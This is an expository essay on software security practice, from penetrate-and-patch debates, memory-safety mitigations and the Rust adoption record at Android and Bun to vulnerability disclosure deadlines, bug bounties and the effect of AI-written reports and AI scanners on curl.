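Van Vleck lists the failure of penetrate and patch among the lessons the Multics developers learned from Schell. The best-known polemic against the method is Marcus Ranum's *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005). Ranum wrote the method out as a short program: look for holes, fix any you find, repeat until there are none, congratulate yourself, and get hacked eventually anyway. He thought this toughened a system by trial and error but left its design as bad as before. If the method worked,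 he argued, Internet Explorer would have run out of security bugs after ten years of two or three a month. The mail programs Postfix and Qmail, which were divided into compartments with separate permissions, had very few bugs.

Ranum also called "Hacking is Cool" a dumb idea. He thought that companies encouraged break-ins by paying hackers and buying their books. He also thought that security specialists who learned to use exploits were acquiring skills that would become outdated once everyone had patched the holes, and that they would do better to learn how to design secure systems. He predicted that the idea would be dead within ten years. Twelve years after that prediction, Alex Stamos made a similar complaint at Black Hat.

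Ranum had been more ambivalent in *The Network Police Blotter* (2000), a column in the magazine ;login:. One of the biggest problems with patches was getting users to install them, so he wanted software that would update itself. But he feared that automatic updates would further legitimize penetrate and patch and tempt vendors to test less before release.

In Errata Security's blog post *Why the "Pentrate and Patch" idea is not only great* (2008), a security tester replied that Ranum had caricatured the method. A competent tester who gets in with a guessed password recommends a better password policy, and one who exploits a buffer overflow recommends non-executable memory as well as a patch. The blogger also rejected the argument from Internet Explorer because vendors keep adding new code with new bugs, and claimed that ten years of auditing would have removed all the bugs if development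 had stopped. The blogger's main objection was that telling programmers to build software correctly the first time was useless if they did not know what correct meant. Some programmers the blogger met still did not believe that overflows were exploitable, and the way to convince them was to exploit one. The blogger added that Ranum worked for Tenable, which sold tools for the method, though the blogger also made a living from it.

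The blogger's strongest point is that builders learn from attacks on their systems, and the Multics record supports it. The Multics developers were able and careful, but they thought their architecture and coding were adequate until Karger and Schell showed them otherwise. In 1984 the evaluators expected to find nothing serious, but found serious flaws. Both cases contradict Ranum's claim that testing a well-designed system is pointless.

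But the record also gives reason to doubt the blogger's hope that enough auditing would remove every bug. Ring 0 often had to check information that a user's program had left in memory. If it checked the information and then read it again before acting on it, the user could change it in between. In 1973 researchers at MIT searched ring 0 for this mistake and found at least eight exploitable cases. To prevent it, ring 0 only had to copy the information before checking it. The 1984 evaluators still found many more such errors, though most were harmless. Some may have been new, since Honeywell kept changing Multics in those years. Programmers had to remember the fix each time because the system did not enforce it.

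Ranum was also right that patching leaves the design unchanged. Attacks on Multics led to repairs and helped get the secrecy labels adopted, and Honeywell could add both to the existing system. The kernel would have taken years of funding and made the product slower, and the attacks did not persuade anyone to keep paying for it.

His worry about careers does not fit Karger and Schell, who both went on to build kernels. Schell worked on GEMSOS, a small kernel that earned an A1 rating, and Karger worked on a kernel for Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX computers. Digital also sought an A1 rating but canceled the product, partly because too few customers wanted it.

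## Memory-safe languages against find-and-fix security

Most operating systems after Multics used C, which lacks PL/I's length limits, and their makers spent decades finding and fixing the resulting errors one at a time. More recently, some companies have begun to write new code in languages that prevent most of these errors. Their vulnerability records make it possible to compare penetrate and patch with defense by construction in widely used products.

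### What memory corruption is

Suppose a C program reserves ten bytes for a user's name and uses the next byte to record whether the user is an administrator. The programmer forgets to check the length of the name. An ordinary user enters eleven letters, and the program writes the eleventh over the administrator byte. C treats any nonzero value as "yes", so the user now has an administrator's powers. The program does not crash or report an error.

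The program here wrote in the wrong place, but a program can also use memory at the wrong time. In a use-after-free error, it gives back memory but keeps the address and uses it later, when the memory may hold something else, perhaps data that an attacker chose. A memory-safe language prevents both kinds of error.

### Mitigations and bypasses

For many years engineers also relied on mitigations, which leave the errors in the program but make them harder to exploit. Four became common, and attackers found ways around each of them.

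In 1998 Crispin Cowan and colleagues published StackGuard, a change to a C compiler that puts a check value, called a canary, between a function's buffers and its return address. The function checks the canary before it returns and stops the program if the value has changed. The classic attack fails because an overflow that runs straight through to the return address has to overwrite the canary. The canary does not protect the administrator byte, which an overflow reaches first. Attackers also used separate flaws to read the canary from memory, then wrote the same value back.

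Attackers got around non-executable memory by reusing the program's own code, as in return-oriented programming, which requires knowing where that code is. Address randomization, which spread in the 2000s, loads the parts of a program at unpredictable positions. On the 32-bit computers of the time, there were too few positions to prevent guessing. In 2004 Hovav Shacham and colleagues studied a version with 65,536 possible positions and could guess the right one in a few minutes on average. Newer computers have far more positions, but a library moves as a block, so a flaw that reveals one address in it reveals the rest.

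Control-flow integrity, which Martín Abadi and colleagues proposed in 2005, restricts where a program can jump. The designers work out in advance which destinations are legitimate for each jump, and the program checks the destination before jumping. To run faster, many practical versions allowed far more destinations than necessary. In 2014 and 2015 several groups, including one with Nicholas Carlini, showed that attackers could still do harm using only permitted jumps. Other attacks change only data, like the overflow in the example above, which would pass every check because the program never jumps anywhere unusual.

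Mitigations made attacks harder, since an attacker who once needed one flaw now often needs several. But a program with many flaws has several to use. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, Google's account of its experience with the Rust language, notes that attackers can chain memory errors to get past defenses, including those designed to stop such attacks. Reducing the number of flaws therefore makes these defenses more effective.

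### How a language prevents the errors

A bounds check fixes the ten-byte buffer. Before each access, the program compares the position with the buffer's size and stops or reports an error if the position is outside the buffer. Nearly all modern languages do this automatically, but C and C++ do not. The compiler can omit a check when it can prove the position is always valid.

Use-after-free is harder to prevent because the program has to know when a piece of memory is no longer needed. Java, Go, Python and JavaScript use garbage collection, which runs alongside the program and frees memory the program can no longer reach. The programmer never frees memory by hand, so the program cannot hold the address of memory that has been freed. However, garbage collection uses more memory and may pause the program at inconvenient moments, so most kernels and drivers don't use it.

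Rust gets the same result from rules that the compiler checks before the program runs. Each value has one owner, and when the owner goes out of scope, the program frees the value exactly once. If a programmer moves the value to a new owner, the compiler rejects any later use of the old name. Other parts of the program may borrow a value through a reference, but no reference may outlast the owner. At any moment, a value may have either many read-only references or a single one that allows writing.

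The rule about writing prevents a common mistake. A program saves the address of an item in a list, then adds items until the list outgrows its space. The program moves the list somewhere larger, and the saved address now points to memory the program has given up. Rust treats the saved address as a loan. Adding an item requires write access, which isn't allowed while the loan lasts, so the compiler rejects the program.

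Some work is impossible under these rules, such as controlling hardware directly or calling a C library. Rust allows such work in unsafe blocks, which are marked sections where the programmer may do a few additional things that the compiler cannot check, while its other checks still apply. A well-designed module keeps its unsafe code behind functions that no caller can misuse, so reviewers can concentrate on a small part of the program. A mistake in the unsafe code breaks the guarantee, even for callers who wrote only safe code.

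### Microsoft's and Google's records

In February 2019 Matt Miller, a Microsoft security engineer, presented an analysis of the vulnerabilities the company had fixed since 2006, sorted by cause. Each year about 70% of them were memory errors. Google's Chrome team found about the same share in 2020 among 912 serious bugs in its browser. Microsoft's share hardly changed over the years, which suggests that finding and fixing bugs had not made memory errors a smaller part of the problem. The company was also adopting several of the mitigations described above during that time. These may still have helped, because a flaw is counted even if a mitigation makes it harder to exploit.

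Android's record covers a longer period after a change of language. Google publishes monthly security bulletins for Android and has classified the vulnerabilities in them by cause. The table combines figures from Google (2022), Google (2024) and Vander Stoep. The last column is calculated from the other two, so it is approximate.

| Year | Memory errors | Share of all Android vulnerabilities | Other vulnerabilities |
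|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | about 70 |
| 2022 | 85 | 35% | about 160 |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% | about 115 |
| 2025 | not stated | under 20% | not stated |

Memory errors fell by more than 80% in five years, but Rust cannot explain the early part of the fall. Google's chart of new code shows very little Rust before 2023, and the count had already dropped from 223 to 85 by then. Some of the decline probably came from more new code in Java and Kotlin, which use garbage collection, and some may have come from better testing and mitigations. Google reports that the share of memory errors closely tracks the share of new code in unsafe languages, but this is a correlation in a single product.

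The figures for Rust itself are more direct. By November 2025 Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, and Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in them, which it fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, against about 1,000 per million in Google's historical data for C and C++. One vulnerability is a small sample, but even if the code hid five more, the density would still be about 800 times lower. However, researchers have had less time to examine the Rust code, and the historical figure may be inflated by components with an unusually bad record, such as the media code that Google singled out in 2022.

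The flaw was an overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image decoder, and a mitigation in Android's default memory allocator would have contained it. The allocator surrounds large buffers with pages that no program can access. The overflow hit one of these pages and crashed the program, which also helped Google find the error.

Vander Stoep also compared Rust and C++ development, using changes of similar size by Google's Android programmers, many of whom work in both languages. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Google rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes. Programmers were not randomly assigned a language, and new Rust components may be easier to change than old C++ ones, so some of the gap may come from the work rather than the language. But the figures at least contradict the expectation that the safer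 language would slow development.

### Why Google can leave the old code alone

Android still contains a great deal of C and C++, and Google has not tried to rewrite it all. It concentrates on new code because vulnerabilities are most common there. As long as nobody changes a piece of code, people keep finding and fixing its flaws without adding new ones. Studies of vulnerability lifetimes find roughly exponential decay. If a vulnerability survives for τ years on average, the fraction left after t years is

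e^(−t/τ)

Google estimates that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. The lower figure corresponds to an average vulnerability lifetime of about four years, and the higher figure to about two and a half years.

In a product with 1,000 memory errors that last two and a half years on average, people remove about 400 errors a year. If programmers also add 400 a year in new C++ code, the total stays at 1,000 indefinitely. If they instead write all new code in a memory-safe language, the same repair effort leaves about 670 errors after one year, 300 after three and 135 after five, without rewriting any existing code.

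The blogger who answered Marcus Ranum's criticism of "penetrate and patch" was therefore partly right. Auditing does gradually reduce the number of flaws in code that has stopped changing, but it is unlikely to keep up when new flaws are steadily added.

However, the decay depends on how hard people search, and better tools can find flaws that earlier searches missed. Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, who formerly led the US government's Secure by Design program, stress in announcing their new nonprofit that AI tools found many such flaws in old code in 2026. The March 2026 Android bulletin included a memory-corruption flaw in a Qualcomm display component that attackers were already exploiting, according to BeyondMachines (2026). Old code can stay in use for a while without increasing the total number of flaws, but users remain exposed to those still in it.

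### The cost of rewriting and the Bun port

The most common objection to memory-safe languages is that rewriting the world's software would cost too much. Fastly's *Your secure-by-design future is available today* makes this argument about the billions of lines of unsafe code already in use. It suggests running such code inside WebAssembly, a format that confines a program to its own area of memory, and Fastly sells a platform that works this way. This limits what an attacker can reach, though an overflow can still damage data inside that area.

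Part of the answer is the decay described above, and another part is to replace only the most exposed pieces. Chrome now uses Rust to read PNG images, JSON data and web fonts, all of which come from untrusted websites. The Pixel 10 phone's modem also received a Rust component, which reads the messages that translate internet names into addresses, according to BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade*. SoylentNews reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel, wants Rust for new kernel code but told a 2026 conference that he did not want existing C rewritten unless the person responsible for the file chooses to do it.

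Full rewrites may also be getting easier. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes converting Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside the browser, from Zig to Rust in 11 days in May. Zig, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and its team kept fixing use-after-free errors and memory leaks. One error was another form of the moving-list mistake, in which a table of network connections moved its entries while other code still held their addresses. Sumner thought a conversion by hand would occupy three engineers full-time for a year, so realistically it would never have happened.

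He used AI agents running an unreleased model from Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him. He first spent about three hours working out with the model how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and had agents determine how long each piece of data needed to stay in memory. He tried the method on three files and then applied it to all 1,448, with up to 64 agents at once. One agent wrote each file and two others looked for errors in it. The code did not compile at first, and the agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors. They then fixed test failures until the existing test suite, which makes over a million checks on some systems, passed on every platform. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at public prices.

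Compiling was not enough to make the code correct. In one case a reviewing agent found that the new code freed some memory while a C library was still using it, a use-after-free at the boundary where Rust's checks end. Sumner also lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. One involved an off-by-one error in the old code that could write past the end of a table. On Mac and Linux the team had compiled Bun with Zig's bounds checks switched off. The Rust version's bounds check made it crash instead, which is usually much better for security than silent corruption.

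Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs that he could reproduce in the old one. The programmer Willison (2026) checked a related claim, that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, already ran on the Rust version, and found evidence for it in his own installation. But nobody has yet published an independent count of vulnerabilities before and after. Many old C programs also lack anything like Sumner's test suite, which was unusually good and did not depend on the program's language.

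It is also unclear how much Zig was to blame for Bun's bugs. Sumner writes that other Zig projects do not have these bugs and attributes them to Bun's unusual mixture of garbage-collected and manually managed memory. Kelley, Zig's creator, replies in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that he remembers Sumner as an enthusiastic beginner who took on problems he was not yet equipped to solve. The port is good evidence that conversion can be cheap for one well-tested program, but weaker evidence about how much conversion improves security.

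### Unsafe code, other bugs and safer hardware

About 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks, and so is about 4% of the converted Bun. If a line of unsafe Rust were as dangerous as a line of C, Android's 200,000 or so unsafe lines would contain about 200 memory vulnerabilities, but Google has found one. Vander Stoep suggests this is partly because most checks remain on inside unsafe blocks and reviewers examine those blocks more closely.

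Unsafe code in a widely used library is more worrying, since one mistake can affect many programs. In November 2026, *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reported that Microsoft's FORGE Lab had used an AI-based scanner to find several such flaws in Rust's standard library. In some cases, entirely safe code could trigger them. The unsafe code had relied on other code not to stop partway through an operation, on users to supply correct components, or on the underlying system to behave as expected. A similar problem occurred on a smaller scale in Linux, where one of the first Rust components in the kernel, which draws a QR code after a crash, did not check the size of its buffer and could have written all over memory.

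These cases refute the claim that Rust programs cannot have memory errors, but they do not show that such errors are as common in Rust as in C. Comparing entries in vulnerability databases is a poor way to find out because, as Kobzol (2026) warns in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, the two communities treat potential vulnerabilities differently. Rust programmers generally regard a library as faulty if any safe use of it could corrupt memory, even if no real program uses it that way. When a C library corrupts memory because a caller passed it a bad address, people normally blame the caller.

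Memory safety also doesn't prevent mistakes in a program's logic. Kobzol gives the example of a developer who forgets to restrict an administration page to administrators, which can happen in any language. Rust would have prevented the memory error in the ten-byte buffer example, which also gave a user administrator powers, but not this mistake. In the Android table, memory errors fell, but other vulnerabilities were more numerous in 2024 than in 2019. Google argues that memory errors are still the right priority because they tend to be more severe, easier to reach remotely and more likely to be exploited.

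Hardware can protect C code without a rewrite. Under CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, each address carries the limits of the memory it may be used for, and the processor blocks any access outside them. CHERI would stop the program at the eleventh letter of the name. Much existing C code needs only modest changes to run this way. But CHERI requires processors that mainstream phones and servers do not yet have. It also turns an error into a crash when the program runs, whereas Rust's compiler catches many errors before release. The two can work together, since CHERI could also contain mistakes in unsafe Rust.

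### Government guidance

The US National Security Agency recommended memory-safe languages in November 2022, citing the 70% figures from Microsoft and Google, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Guide Helps Firms Protect Against Memory Safety Vulnerabilities*. In February 2024 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director made the same recommendation to software makers and presented hardware and mathematical proof as complementary approaches. Later that year the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI asked makers of existing products written in unsafe languages to publish a memory-safety plan by the start of 2026. CISA revised its advice again in June 2025, according to LeMagIT's *Programmation : pourquoi et comment passer aux langages « memory-safe »*.

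None of this is binding on software companies. CISA's newer guide for federal agencies that use open-source software mostly covers find-and-fix measures, namely choosing well-maintained projects, tracking components and installing patches quickly (Help Net Security, *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software*, 2026). Zabierek and Lord had persuaded hundreds of companies to sign a voluntary pledge to build safer products (DiMolfetta, *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*, 2026). They have since left CISA, and in November 2026 launched the Software Safety Institute to press for the same change from outside government.

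### What the breakers contributed, and why it took so long

Company staff with automated tools found some of the vulnerabilities in Miller's and Google's tallies, and outside researchers found others. Without their work, nobody could have shown how large the class of memory-safety flaws was. Attack research also undermined the hope that mitigations would be enough. But it was sorting thousands of old flaws by cause that changed the argument. This required no new attacks, and companies could have done it much earlier.

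The breakers did not invent the remedy either. Algol compilers checked array bounds in the 1960s. Tony Hoare, who led work on one of them, recalled in his 1980 Turing Award lecture that his company's customers unanimously refused an option to switch the checks off for speed. Lisp had garbage collection by about 1960, and Java brought both protections to a mass market in 1995. For most ordinary applications, the remedy was decades old when Miller gave his talk.

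Operating system developers had fewer options. They could have used bounds checks, which PL/I partly provided in Multics, but there was no widely usable way to prevent use-after-free without garbage collection until Rust's first stable release in 2015. Google began supporting Rust in Android in 2021, so this part of the delay lasted about six years, which is not long for an operating system.

Other reasons for the delay have little to do with technology. C came with Unix, and each year's new C code made it harder to switch to another language. *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (Zabierek and Lord, 2026) attributes the delay mainly to a market that rewards speed over safety while customers bear the cost of defects. The mitigations may also have contributed by making C tolerable enough to keep, though there is no way to check how companies would have acted without them.

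## Vulnerability disclosure rules and bug bounties

Most software still becomes safer one repair at a time, because much old code stays in use and memory-safe languages do not prevent mistakes in logic. Usually, somebody finds a flaw and reports it to the vendor, the company or project that makes the software. The vendor confirms the flaw, judges its severity and writes a patch. If the software is a component, other companies have to put the patch into their own products. Users then have to install the update. Until they do, attackers who learn of the flaw can use it against them.

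Disclosure rules govern who learns about a flaw and when. Finders and vendors have argued about them for more than thirty years, mainly over whether publishing a flaw protects users by forcing the vendor to fix it or harms users by informing attackers.

### From private reports to a 90-day deadline

In the 1980s, people who found security flaws normally told the vendor privately and waited. The CERT Coordination Center, which the US government funded at Carnegie Mellon University after the Morris worm of 1988, collected reports and published advisories once vendors had patches. Many people who reported flaws complained that vendors ignored them, since a flaw nobody had heard of did the vendor no harm. In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where people posted flaws in full, often with exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack), a practice supporters called full disclosure.

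Marcus Ranum attacked the practice in his ;login: column of October 2000, where he answered five arguments for it:

- *Publishing details teaches programmers to avoid similar bugs.* Ranum replied that most of the holes attackers were using belonged to familiar categories, such as the buffer overflows that the Morris worm had exploited twelve years earlier.
- *Publicity forces vendors to issue patches.* He thought that careful vendors would do so anyway and that careless ones would hardly notice.
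- *Releasing an exploit forces users to install the patch.* Few users followed security news, he answered, and a study by Dan Farmer had indicated that more than 60% of internet sites ran web servers with documented holes.
- *Attackers may already know.* Usually only a few did, in his view, and publication told all the others.
- *Defenders need exploits to test their systems.* He noted that a tool could almost always check for a flaw without breaking in, for example by telling the user that a program needed an upgrade.

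Ranum thought published exploits harmed ordinary users, who were attacked by people using downloaded tools they did not understand. He wanted people who found vulnerabilities to work with vendors, and vendors to be held responsible for knowingly selling dangerous software. If people insisted on releasing exploits, he thought they should at least warn users two or three weeks ahead.

Research suggests that publishing a flaw increases attacks but also makes vendors patch faster. In 2012 Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş used records from 11 million computers to study 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before they were published. These attacks went on for an average of 312 days before publication, and afterward the number of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. In 2010 Ashish Arora and colleagues reported, using CERT's records and a commercial database, that publishing a flaw made its vendor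 nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. The exact figure is uncertain because the flaws weren't chosen for publication at random.

CERT adopted a compromise in the month Ranum's column appeared. It would tell the vendor first, then publish 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch existed. Many vendors preferred coordinated disclosure with no deadline, where the finder stays silent until the vendor is ready. Google's researchers worked that way for over a decade. Google Project Zero (2019), the company's team for finding unknown flaws in widely used products, recalls that many fixes took over six months and some never came.

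Project Zero began in 2014 with a 90-day disclosure deadline. In 2015 it added a 14-day extension for vendors who commit to releasing a patch within those 14 days. ITPro's *Google's Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* describes a 2020 change that made it wait the full 90 days by default, even if the patch came sooner. Since 2021 it has published details 30 days after a patch that meets the deadline, which gives users time to install it. The deadline is seven days for a flaw that attackers are already using.

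By July 2025 Project Zero had published 95 of 2,131 flaws without a patch, so vendors had met the deadline in 95.5% of cases. The team argues that publishing these did little harm because its reports usually cover only one of the flaws an attack needs, and an attacker skilled enough to supply the others could probably have found a substitute for that one. The team is judging its own policy here, but mitigations do often force attackers to combine flaws. Project Zero also concedes that some vendors have prioritized its reports over those without deadlines, so some of the faster patching may have delayed fixes for flaws that others reported.

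Private disclosure has become a norm for academics too. Sri Ramulu, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, read all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024 and found 257 that mention disclosing vulnerabilities. All of these rules are designed for flaws that can be patched, but a patch could not protect images that artists had already treated with a tool called Glaze and published.

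### How long a fix takes to reach users

Copy Fail, a flaw in Linux, shows how long users can remain exposed after a fix exists. It let anyone with an ordinary account on a computer take full control of the machine. The flaw entered the Linux kernel with version 4.14, which came out in 2017, according to *CVE-2026-31431* (James, 2026), a post to a security mailing list.

| Date | Event | Who remained exposed |
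|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Developers add the flaw by mistake | Anyone running the new version, without knowing it |
| Some months before May 2026 | The finders report it to the kernel's security team | The same people |
| By late April 2026 | Version 6.18.22 includes a fix | Users of kernels without the fix |
| April 29 | The finders publish details and a working exploit | The same users, now against anyone who downloads it |
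| Soon afterward | Ubuntu releases a stopgap that switches off the faulty module | Users who have not installed the stopgap |
| May 15 | Deadline for US federal agencies to patch | Everyone else who has not patched |

Most people get Linux from a distribution such as Ubuntu, which packages the kernel with other software. Distributions often stay on an older kernel and copy selected fixes into it. Patched kernels for Ubuntu had not yet arrived when the exploit came out, according to the forum thread *Cve-2026-31431 [danger]*. Someone able to read the kernel's public source code could have spotted the fix earlier. For this reason, Project Zero regards a public source-code patch as roughly equivalent to disclosure.

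Distributions complained that nobody had warned them. One developer called the process opaque and seemingly hostile, and Greg Kroah-Hartman, posting as greg k-h, asked whether it was hostile to distributions that did not follow the stable kernel releases. His question was fair, because the fix was available to anyone who took every update, but companies avoid doing that because an update may break something they rely on. Four days before publication, the kernel's developers had rated the flaw 7.8 out of 10, but they rated 168 flaws that day, so the rating did little to single it out. *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (2026) is a reply from the kernel side to a question about what the finders had originally sent. Its writer did not remember, because it was "hundreds, if not thousands, of reports ago."

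The US deadline listed in *Policy Pulse* (2026) came from a catalog of flaws that attackers are known to be using. It bound only civilian federal agencies, so companies did not have to meet it. Kernel updates also usually take effect only after a restart, which operators of busy servers prefer to postpone.

Willis (2025), who manages Project Zero, calls the delay between a component maker's fix and its arrival in finished products the "upstream patch gap." To shorten it, his team began a trial in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team announces the vendor, the product and the date the deadline expires, but no technical details. Companies that use the component can then ask its maker about the coming fix.

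The log of this trial, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, can be used to check how far the gap has closed. By November 3, 2026, it listed 57 completed cases from that year's reports, with a median fix time of 42 days. Microsoft fixed one Windows flaw in 8 days, and users could install the update the same day. For 46 of the 57 cases, however, the log gives the date of the first protected device as "Unknown". These include the flaws in Linux and in an Adobe library for photo files, whose fixes other products have to adopt separately. "Unknown" may only mean that nobody has checked, so it does not prove that devices remained open to attack. Six more flaws had passed their deadline without a fix, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. Google had known about two of the Pixel flaws for 231 days.

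### Whether looking for flaws protects anyone

All this work is worthwhile only if attackers would otherwise have found the same flaws. In 2004 Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, doubted that they would. A simplified version of his comparison uses S for the damage attackers do while only they know about a flaw, and D for the damage after it becomes public, mostly to users who are slow to patch. If a defender finds the flaw and publishes it, users suffer D. If the defender leaves it alone, attackers find it with probability p, and users then suffer S + D, because secret attacks eventually come to light. Publishing is better for users only if

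p > D / (S + D)

If the two kinds of damage are equal, p has to exceed one half for looking to be justified, and if secret attacks do four times as much damage, p has to exceed one fifth. The comparison leaves out the cost of searching and patching, which would raise both thresholds.

Rescorla estimated indirectly how likely two people are to find the same flaw. If software contains few flaws, each discovery removes a noticeable share of them, so the rate of discovery should fall over time. He examined records for several operating systems and found no clear decline. This suggested that the number of flaws is very large, in which case two people would rarely find the same one.

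Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter tested the idea on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers keep careful records, and published the results in 2006. They covered 15 releases over seven and a half years and traced each of 140 reported flaws to the version that introduced it. About 62% were already present in the first version they studied. People reported those old flaws less often over time, but the decline was slow, and half of the flaws survived for at least 2.6 years. Google later found, similarly, that unchanged code gets safer with age. OpenBSD's developers audit their code more than most, though, so other systems may improve more slowly.

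Direct estimates of rediscovery vary with the data. In 2017, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android and a cryptographic library, and estimated that a second person finds 15% to 20% of them within a year. The same year, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 secret exploits collected by a private group. They estimated that outsiders found and published about 5.7% of such a collection each year, and that an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average. Public bug hunters use similar tools on the same popular targets, so they probably find the same flaws as each other more often than the public finds those held by a secretive group. The RAND figure is closer to what Rescorla's argument requires, but at 5.7% a year, the chance of rediscovery passes one fifth within four years.

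By 2026 people were finding the same flaws at nearly the same time. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the traffic-balancing program HAProxy, told the Swedish electronics magazine etn.se that developers were giving up on keeping reports secret until a patch was ready, because secrecy was "pointless for vulnerabilities found by widely available tools." The article, *New problem*, also mentions the same flaw being reported several days in a row. If an AI tool finds a flaw for one user, it will often find it for another, so the chance of rediscovery may be far higher than in Rescorla's day. That would greatly weaken both his argument against looking for flaws and the argument for waiting 90 days. Himanshu Anand, a security researcher quoted in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, points out that the 90-day deadline assumes the finder is probably alone.

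There is better evidence that deadlines speed repairs. Ryan Schoen of Project Zero reported in 2022 that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the team's findings in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. For bugs reported from 2019 to 2021, Linux developers took 25 days on average, Apple 69 and Microsoft 83. The figures have no comparison group without a deadline, and vendors had other reasons to get faster in those years.

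### Payment for a flaw

A bug bounty is a reward that a vendor pays to outsiders who report flaws under its rules. Netscape offered one in 1995, and Mozilla and Google later made the practice common. Unlike an attack paper, a bounty report earns credit only if the vendor accepts it. Vendors usually forbid disclosure until they have a fix, which also gives the finder a reason to help write one.

In 2013 Matthew Finifter, Devdatta Akhawe and David Wagner studied two of the largest bounty programs, Chrome's and Firefox's. Over about three years, Chrome's program paid roughly $580,000 in 501 bounties and Firefox's paid roughly $570,000 in 190. Bounty hunters had reported 28% of the flaws that Chrome fixed in its released versions, and 24% of Firefox's. Each program cost about as much per day as one full-time security engineer, and the researchers doubted that one engineer could have found as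 many flaws. In 2020 Thomas Walshe and Andrew Simpson similarly found, from a wider set of programs, that running one for a year cost less on average than hiring two additional engineers. Neither comparison fully includes the time that vendors' staff spend reading bad reports.

That time matters most for small teams, and curl has an unusually complete record of it. curl, a free program and library for moving data over the internet, runs in phones, cars, televisions and most online services. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and leader, published the accounts of its bounty on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. Between April 2019 and late 2024 the project received 477 reports. It confirmed 73 as vulnerabilities and 92 as ordinary bugs, and 311 were neither. It had paid $84,260 for 69 flaws, about $1,220 each. Only 27 people had earned a reward, and one, Harry Sintonen, had earned 25.

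Three or four members of the curl team read each report, and each spent at least half an hour on it. Assuming three readers at half an hour each, the team spent about 10 hours reading for each flaw it confirmed when 15% of reports were real, and more than 30 hours when the share fell below 5%.

Bounties also favor speed over careful analysis. Programs normally pay only the first person to report a flaw, so someone who spends weeks analyzing it may earn nothing. Thomas Maillart and colleagues found in 2017 that hunters tended to move to newly opened programs, where easy flaws remained. Older programs, whose remaining flaws are harder to find, may therefore get less attention unless they raise their rewards.

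An ordinary bounty also doesn't pay anyone to remove a whole class of flaws. curl paid around $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one. Under that scale, a design change that made ten such flaws impossible would have earned nothing. Vendors have tried to pay for this kind of work. Google has rewarded security improvements to open-source projects since 2013. Microsoft's BlueHat Prize of 2012 gave $200,000 to Vasilis Pappas for a defense against return-oriented programming, and two years later Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published a way around it. Judges of such prizes, like reviewers of defense papers, have difficulty telling whether a defense will withstand later attacks.

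### AI reports and curl's closed bounty

In 2025 curl's bounty drew many reports that Stenberg calls slop, which were written with chatbots and described nonexistent flaws confidently and at length. They made up about a fifth of that year's submissions by early July. According to LWN's account of a talk he gave, Stenberg made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned reporters could open new accounts. curl ended the bounty on January 31, 2026, after 87 confirmed flaws and more than $100,000 in rewards. Other open-source programs in HackerOne's comparison, such as Ruby and Node, had not seen a similar rise, so curl's trouble in 2025 was probably not typical.

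The slop stopped within weeks, but reports kept coming. In daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that the share that were real had returned to 15% to 16%. Nearly all the reports still showed signs of AI. Ending the payments may have driven away people hoping for easy money, but better AI models probably contributed more to the improvement. Maintainers of Firefox, git, the Linux kernel and many other projects told him they saw the same trend, though not all of them had closed a bounty. By late May curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026).

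Maintainers also chose to use AI tools. Three of these tools led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, including fixes for perhaps a dozen or more vulnerabilities. In May, Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release because it was so good at finding flaws, examined 178,000 lines of curl and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The team accepted one, of low severity, and Stenberg concluded that the excitement had been mostly marketing. However, the earlier tools had already found the easier bugs, so the result reflects the state of curl's code more than Mythos's ability. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, told his mailing list that a week's review by the security firm Trail of Bits, apparently using OpenAI's models, also led to one confirmed vulnerability out of 22 issues.

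In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic found a far more serious flaw using the company's new scanner for open-source code. A malicious server could interrupt an upload in a way that caused a use-after-free error in curl, then fill the freed memory with its own data and, under rare conditions, make curl run the server's code. Stenberg's team confirmed the report within hours on September 15 and shortened the eight-week release cycle to six weeks. Stenberg called the flaw one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time, though he expected most attempts to exploit it would only crash the program.

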